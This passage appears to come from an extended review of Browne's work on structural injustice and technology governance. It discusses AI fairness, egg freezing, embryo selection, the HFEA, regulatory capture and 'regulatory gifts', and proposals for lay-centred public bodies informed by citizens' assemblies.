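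Other scholars have applied Young's theory to AI without adopting Browne's strict version of it. Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that algorithmic fairness, the field that develops statistical tests for bias, overlooks structural injustice. Himmelreich and Lim explain that this can happen because fairness requires treating like cases alike, and in an unjust society it is hard to know which cases are alike. Two applicants with different test scores may differ in ability or only in the schools they could attend. A university that applies the same cut-off to both treats them equally but may still reproduce the inequality between their schools.

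Himmelreich and Lim also think that weighing harms against benefits is too narrow. For example, advertising a Black neighbourhood to tourists as edgy and exotic may hurt no identifiable resident, and could even benefit a resident who rents out a flat, but it reinforces a stereotype. They share Browne's view that people who are not to blame for an injustice still have some responsibility to address it.

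Himmelreich and Lim define structural injustice differently from Browne. For them, an injustice is structural if social structures best explain it, whether or not anyone can trace part of it to a particular decision. Their hospital example therefore counts as structural even though researchers found the faulty label. This definition is more useful to an engineer, who can investigate a system without first deciding that no one is at fault, while Browne's is more useful for deciding what the law can be expected to do. Himmelreich and Lim admit that even social scientists struggle to capture structural injustice, so engineers and officials are unlikely to manage on their own.

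*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) comes closer to Browne in describing how a whole causal chain can produce injustice with no blame or liability at any particular point. But it also assumes that data scientists and decision-makers are responsible for the social consequences of their systems. It uses mathematical models to study how a decision affects people's later opportunities. Such models could show which link in the chain is worth changing, so it may be possible to identify the causes of an injustice even when no one is to blame.

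Browne's 2023 chapter on AI seems to have attracted little detailed discussion. The clearest exception is Branford and Kraft's work on benchmarks, which draws on the chapter. Harrison's review of *Feminist AI*, the collection that includes the chapter, mentions Browne among the contributors who use the idea of "racial capitalism". Schelenz's 2025 article on Black feminism and AI cites the collection as a whole for its many feminist approaches.

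### Egg freezing at work

Browne's second technology is egg freezing, which raises the question of what happens when an employer offers something that many people want. *The Problems with Employer-Funded Elective Egg Freezing* (Hammond, 2023) lists Meta, Google, Netflix, Uber and Apple among the companies that pay some of the cost for employees who freeze their eggs for non-medical reasons. A woman who freezes her eggs can use them to try to have a child through IVF when she is older, but she is not guaranteed a baby.

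Imogen Goold and Julian Savulescu argued in 2009 that egg freezing gives women some of the reproductive freedom that men already have. In *Technology, Fertility and Public Policy*, Browne responds to Savulescu and others who recommend egg freezing as a way to make workplaces more equal. Drawing on Young and the philosopher Sally Haslanger, she argues that public policy should take a wider structural view.

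Individual decisions to freeze eggs might together disadvantage other women. One woman freezes her eggs because she wants a promotion before she has children, and her company pays because it wants to keep her. If enough of her colleagues do the same, managers may come to see early motherhood as a lack of commitment. The company also has less reason to offer shorter hours or childcare, which would help parents at any age. A colleague who would rather have a child at twenty-eight is then worse off, although nobody has threatened her. Each decision to freeze would be a structural action in Browne's sense.

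*Company sponsored egg freezing, an offer you can't refuse?* defends the practice against the charge that it undermines women's autonomy. Employers can make sure employees have the scientific facts, and there is no reason to think employees cannot understand them. An employee might feel pressure to please her employer, but privacy rules could relieve that pressure, because a manager who cannot find out who has used the benefit cannot reward or punish anyone for it.

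This is a good answer to pressure from a particular employer, but it does less to address a change in expectations, because a manager who knows only that the benefit exists can still wonder why an employee did not wait to have children. Whether expectations change in this way is an empirical question. Hammond grants that the benefit has many upsides but treats its effect on workplace culture as something for employers to watch. Browne's argument would be stronger with evidence that companies which pay for egg freezing do less for parents, or that their employees have come to feel obliged to use it.

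### The genetic supermarket

Egg freezing may also create customers for genetic testing. A woman who uses frozen eggs conceives through IVF, so a clinic can test her embryos before choosing one to implant. Carl Djerassi, who led the team that developed the first oral contraceptive, predicted that egg freezing would be commonplace among women in wealthier economies by 2050. He also predicted that embryo testing would become the "ultimate factor" in the egg-freezing market.

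Clinics first used these tests to screen for conditions such as sickle cell disease and Huntington's disease. Browne expects new markets in which companies promise prospective parents a choice of their child's personality traits. She calls this a "genetic supermarket", a term from the political philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined parents ordering what they wanted, within certain moral limits. He thought it a great virtue of this system that no central authority would decide what future human beings should be like.

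For Browne, the difficulty is that no one makes a central decision. Millions of parents could change a population without anyone having chosen or even considered the result. Only a minority of the world's people could afford the technology, and she thinks genetic enhancement would probably make social divisions infinitely deeper. Parents who would rather leave things to chance might also feel they had to buy an advantage for their child once other families had done so, though the advantage would disappear if every family bought it.

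Her prediction depends on how well the technology works. Many genes influence personality, as do upbringing and chance, so companies may promise far more than they can deliver. A parent who paid for a sociable child could sue a company that misled her about the test, but liability rules would be no use against a company whose test worked as advertised, which is when Browne's deeper divide becomes a real possibility.

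## Regulators, the proposal for lay public bodies, and the response to the book

Britain already has a public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), that decides which embryo tests clinics may offer and can refuse one without finding anyone at fault. It also licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and advises the government on new techniques. The government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby. The committee's 1984 report called for an authority independent of government, health authorities and research institutions, and Parliament created the HFEA in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

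Warnock wanted doctors and scientists on the authority but thought the public would not trust it if they dominated. Her report recommended substantial lay membership and a lay chair. The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority and requires them to make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members.

"Lay" here means only that members come from outside the regulated professions. Ministers appoint them, and they are often distinguished in some other field. According to the HFEA's *Meet our Authority members*, Julia Chain, who became chair in April 2021, had worked in legal and managerial roles for more than thirty years and was the first woman to run one of the country's hundred largest law firms.

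In her 2020 article, Browne finds it hard to imagine a better structure for this field. One of her examples is mitochondrial donation, a technique for women who would otherwise pass on a serious disease through their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Doctors move the nuclear DNA from the woman's egg or embryo into a donor's, which has healthy mitochondria. Newspapers wrote of "three-parent babies". The HFEA consulted experts and the public, then recommended that licensed clinics be allowed to offer the technique under strict rules, and Parliament agreed in 2015. A year later the HFEA licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos for research. Browne thinks such cases show that good regulation can help innovation. In the book she is more guarded and sees only "some elements of promise" in Warnock's approach as a model for governing other technologies.

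After the 2010 election, the coalition government planned to abolish the HFEA and give its work to other bodies, mainly the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes. The Public Bodies Act 2011 would have let ministers do this without a new Act of Parliament. One peer pointed out that the two Houses had spent more than a hundred hours debating the laws behind the HFEA. The HFEA survived after a passionate debate, but became subject to regular reviews of whether it should continue to exist.

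The HFEA still regulates the field and has asked for changes to the law it works under, some of which alarmed opponents of embryo research. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* objects that one proposal would open the way to editing the genes of future children through secondary legislation alone, which Parliament usually debates briefly and cannot amend. If the objection is right, a regulator with lay members was asking for less parliamentary control.

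### The regulatory gift

The usual explanation for bad regulation is regulatory capture, in which an industry, usually without bribery, leads its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, said banks had put so much time, money and legal effort into persuading regulators that they were complying with the rules that the regulators' work became extraordinarily difficult. Officials may also depend on a company's experts to understand its products, or come to share the outlook of people they meet every week.

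Browne links the decline of regulators to this largely American school of thought. If regulators usually end up serving the industry they oversee, a government can present weakening them as a cure.

In her 2020 article, Browne calls one form of this the "regulatory gift". A government openly cuts back or redirects regulators in a way that benefits the businesses they regulate, and says it is acting in the public interest. It presents the change as a remedy for waste, secrecy or the power of unelected officials. Business leaders then praise the decision, which makes the government look good at managing the economy. Over time the reform changes what regulators do and even what they see as their purpose.

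Regulatory capture starts with the industry, mostly happens out of sight and affects one regulator at a time, whereas a regulatory gift starts with the government, which advertises it and can apply it to hundreds of regulators at once. Browne admits that intentions are hard to establish in practice. Companies often lobby for deregulation long before a minister announces it, so a single reform could be both capture and a gift.

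Her main example is the programme that began with the Public Bodies Act. By 2015 the government had abolished 290 public bodies and merged another 165 into fewer than 70. It then put pressure on those that remained. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth when they carry out their functions. Under a separate rule, each £1 of new cost to business had to be offset by £2 of savings elsewhere, and later £3.

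Browne argues that the growth duty does not suit a body like the HFEA. If a clinic fails to meet the legal standard, the HFEA cannot license it, even if the clinic would benefit the economy. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, told the government that such a duty would be unnecessary or pernicious. It said regulators already had to act proportionately, and a proportionate decision should not change because of its economic effects.

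The HFEA was also under financial pressure. It got 79 per cent of its income in 2015–16 from fees paid by clinics and laboratories, and it was running a deficit of £885,483. It therefore had to raise more from the businesses it regulated while showing that it was not a burden on them. Browne suggests that such reforms could encourage regulatory capture, since a regulator that needs the industry's approval to survive has a reason to please it.

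Browne's account of the incentives is plausible, but she offers little evidence of actual damage to the HFEA. Its board warned that the measures would probably weaken its ability to enforce its rules, and its annual report listed "loss of regulatory authority" as a risk. Browne does not identify a licence or an inspection whose outcome the measures changed. Most of her evidence dates from 2016 or earlier, before the growth duty took effect in 2017. The two HFEA decisions she praises also came after the wider reforms had begun.

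Governments have continued to make similar changes. The duty now also covers Ofcom, which regulates online safety. In January 2025 the Labour government, which wanted regulators to do more for growth, replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. It appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, at first on an interim basis. The authority was gaining new powers over the largest technology companies at the time. This looks much like a regulatory gift, since ministers made the change openly and defended it as good for the country.

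### Whose interests count

In the fourth chapter, Browne moves on from what regulators have lost and considers how they could change. She offers no simple solution, but argues that one essential step is to ask whose interests are at play when a state governs a technology. A state can coordinate a whole society, which no individual or campaign can do, but its current relationship with the technology industry keeps it from making the decisions needed to address structural injustice. She therefore proposes putting lay people at the centre of public bodies, to change the balance between private and public interests inside the institutions that govern technology.

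If a company wanted to sell embryo tests for sociability in Britain, where the law does not allow it, the company would have an interest in getting a licence, and so might parents who wanted the test. Families who could not afford the test would also have an interest in the decision, because their children would grow up among children whose parents could. But few of these families would hire a lobbyist or even know that a decision was coming.

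Browne acknowledges in the 2020 article that "the public interest" is notoriously hard to define, and distinguishes between a minimal and a more substantive view of it. On the minimal view, regulators keep out unsafe treatments, corrupt practitioners and false advertising, which most companies also want because scandals are bad for business. On the substantive view, regulators also try to anticipate what a practice will do to society and advise the government on how to reduce the risk. A sociability test that was safe and honestly advertised would meet the minimal standard, but under the substantive one the regulator would still have to consider the families who could not afford it.

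Browne's theory implies that democratic institutions have obligations even to people whom nobody has wronged. These people have no claim to compensation, but they can expect a public institution to look for structural harm before it becomes entrenched and to give weight to their interests when it makes decisions. The obligation is weak because imperfect political responsibility lets the state decide how much to do, so no one could sue a regulator for considering an injustice and doing little about it. A permanent body with a legal duty to investigate and publish its reasons would at least make neglect easier to see.

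### From consultation to mini-publics

Governments can ask the public what it thinks through opinion polls, focus groups and consultations, which Browne's chapter covers in a section titled "The Perennial Problem of Public Political Engagement". Part of the problem is what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. One person's vote or opinion so rarely decides anything that studying the issue is hardly worth the effort. A poll on embryo selection would therefore mostly collect first reactions from people who had never had a reason to think about it.

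Consultations reach people who know more, but respondents select themselves. A trade association can pay someone to answer every question, while a person who has never heard of the technology will not reply. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, describes much of the public engagement around Britain's parliaments as occasional and reliant on organised intermediaries. Protest can bring in people whom officials have ignored and force a subject onto the agenda. But protesters cannot grant or refuse a licence and seldom have access to a company's records.

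Mini-publics are meant to address both ignorance and self-selection. According to newDemocracy's *Forms of Mini-Publics*, organisers usually draw members at random while ensuring that the group reflects the population in age, income, education and similar characteristics. They pay the members, who question experts and discuss the issue with a facilitator's help. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman apply the method to AI ethics, with citizens weighing the value conflicts involved in designing a system.

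Most mini-publics dissolve once they have dealt with their issue, and many have no power. Network23's *What’s the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024) describes one from Browne's own field. Twenty-one people affected by genetic conditions considered whether doctors should be able to edit the genes of embryos, and voted to ask the government to allow it in some cases under extremely strict rules. But neither Parliament nor a regulator had commissioned the jury, so nobody in power had to respond, and the jurors expected to have little influence.

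The embryo-editing jury was also unusual in that all its members were affected by genetic conditions. A random sample of the population would contain few people with a rare genetic condition, perhaps none. Young wanted the victims of an injustice to have particular influence, which a random draw does not guarantee. But a jury made up only of affected people leaves out those who might suffer if gene editing became common. A lay body designed to reflect Young's view would probably need some reserved places as well as a lottery.

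Browne proposes bringing lay people into a lasting institution. She wants a "radical reshaping" of public bodies around "lay-centric governance", which goes well beyond adding a citizens' panel to each regulator. The book's index lists membership, regulatory powers, policy recommendations and "mini-public features" among the topics in her discussion of public bodies. The proposal's effect would depend largely on how these fit together. If lay members could only advise, officials could ignore them as easily as the government could ignore the embryo-editing jury. To have more influence than that jury, they would need some control over what the body investigates, a real vote on its decisions, access to companies' information and their own staff.

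### The Irish Citizens' Assembly

In the book, Browne discusses Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, the best-known example of a mini-public that influenced national law. It first met in Dublin Castle in October 2016, following an earlier convention on the constitution. The Irish Politics Forum, a blog by political scientists, called Ireland's repeated use of mini-publics to review a constitution a world first.

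The assembly's most controversial subject was the Eighth Amendment, which since 1983 had given a foetus a right to life equal to its mother's and so prohibited almost all abortions. Politicians had sat alongside citizens in the earlier convention, but not in the new assembly. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, a study of how such bodies are run, attributes this change to the presence of abortion on the agenda, which an independent member of parliament had insisted on in return for supporting a minority government.

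The assembly had a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, and 99 other members. A polling company recruited them to reflect the population's age, sex, social class and region. They spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision, and voted in April 2017. Eighty-seven per cent said the amendment should not stay as it was. Sixty-four per cent recommended making abortion legal without restriction as to reason, though many of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee then proposed allowing it on request up to twelve weeks. In the referendum of 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the amendment.

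This is good evidence that ordinary people can deal with a bitter and technical subject, and that their conclusions can be close to those of the wider public. It does not show that the assembly changed the result, because polls had already found that most people wanted some reform, and campaigners had been working for it for decades. Abortion was also a familiar question that a country could settle with one vote. A regulator of AI would regularly face less familiar decisions, and few of them would go to a referendum.

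In 2018 it emerged that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had attended only one meeting, in January 2018, on how referendums are held, long after the votes on abortion. But the episode showed how much the method depends on recruitment, which outsiders seldom see.

A columnist in The Journal, an Irish news site, complains that the government decides when to hold an assembly, what it discusses and whether to act on its advice. An assembly on gender equality recommended referendums on the constitution's references to women in the home and to the family. A parliamentary committee drafted wording, but the government used its own, and voters heavily rejected both amendments in March 2024. A permanent body with its own legal powers would be less subject to government control, but it would also lack the final popular vote that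 gave the abortion decision much of its authority.

### Experts, voters and companies

Lay members would have to learn about a technology from experts, and whoever chose those experts would influence the members' conclusions. The danger is greater for AI than for abortion because many of the best-informed people work for the companies concerned. Browne partly answers this in the 2020 article, pointing out that elected politicians also know too little to decide highly technical questions, and that a public body exists partly to connect expertise with politics. The HFEA does this by including professionals alongside its lay majority. Longer terms would help lay members question experts more confidently. But after five years of meeting the same company representatives, they might start to think like regulators, with the risks of capture that Browne describes.

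The public would not elect these members either, and could not vote them out. Browne answers a version of this objection when she defends existing regulators. She says that election campaigns rarely touch on the details of regulation, and that reforms meant to make public bodies more democratic allowed ministers to avoid parliamentary debate. This is a fair criticism of the reforms, but it does not make an unelected body accountable. People drawn by lot may resemble the public without having its permission to govern. The procedure for mitochondrial donation is a reasonable compromise, in which the public body investigates and makes recommendations, and Parliament decides on any major change in the law.

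Lay membership should offer some protection against capture. A nurse or bus driver who serves for two years is less likely than a career regulator to be hoping for a job in the industry. Lay membership offers much less protection against a regulatory gift, because the gift comes from outside the body. A government could cut the body's budget, impose a duty to promote growth or abolish it, whoever its members were. Browne's account of British reform therefore suggests that the law would have to protect the body's funding and purpose as well as its membership. Only Parliament can pass such a law, usually when the government wants it, and Browne thinks the state is already too close to the technology industry. The HFEA shows that a government can be persuaded to give power away, but that took six years and a national debate about embryos.

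The HFEA also has the advantage that fertility clinics operate from physical premises, which it can inspect, and need licences, which it can revoke. A company that trains an AI model in California and sells access online is harder to regulate. The HFEA now faces a similar problem with companies abroad. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British IVF patients were obtaining their embryos' genetic data from clinics and paying an American company to rank the embryos for traits such as predicted intelligence. British clinics could not lawfully choose an embryo on that basis, but the patients could still see the rankings.

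A national body would still have considerable power over how people use technology in its own country. It could set rules for the hospitals, employers and courts that buy AI systems, wherever the developer is based. It would have much less influence over which systems companies build, so a lay body in London could restrict hiring software in Britain but could do little about a worldwide fall in demand for human work.

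### Endorsements and reviews

No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book. *New approaches to structural injustice* (2025), a review essay in the *European Journal of Political Theory*, covers recent books by Mantouvalou, Goodin and McKeown but not Browne's.

The publisher prints two endorsements, both from scholars who had been involved in the project. John Dunn, an emeritus professor of political theory at Cambridge, calls the book "imaginative and audacious" and says it shows how to revitalise a state institution. Browne thanks him in her acknowledgements for reading and discussing drafts. Anthony Bertelli, who studies public administration, considers the book required reading for anyone seriously interested in the modern regulatory state. In 2021 he was the discussant when Browne presented her ideas on public bodies at Penn State University, and he took part in a workshop on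 lay governance that she co-hosted.

According to Bertelli, the book's answer to regulatory capture is regulators' independence from politics, which he thinks can help them understand public interests accurately. His endorsement does not mention lay members, the most distinctive part of Browne's proposal. Independence alone does not require lay members, since a board of well-protected experts could also be independent.
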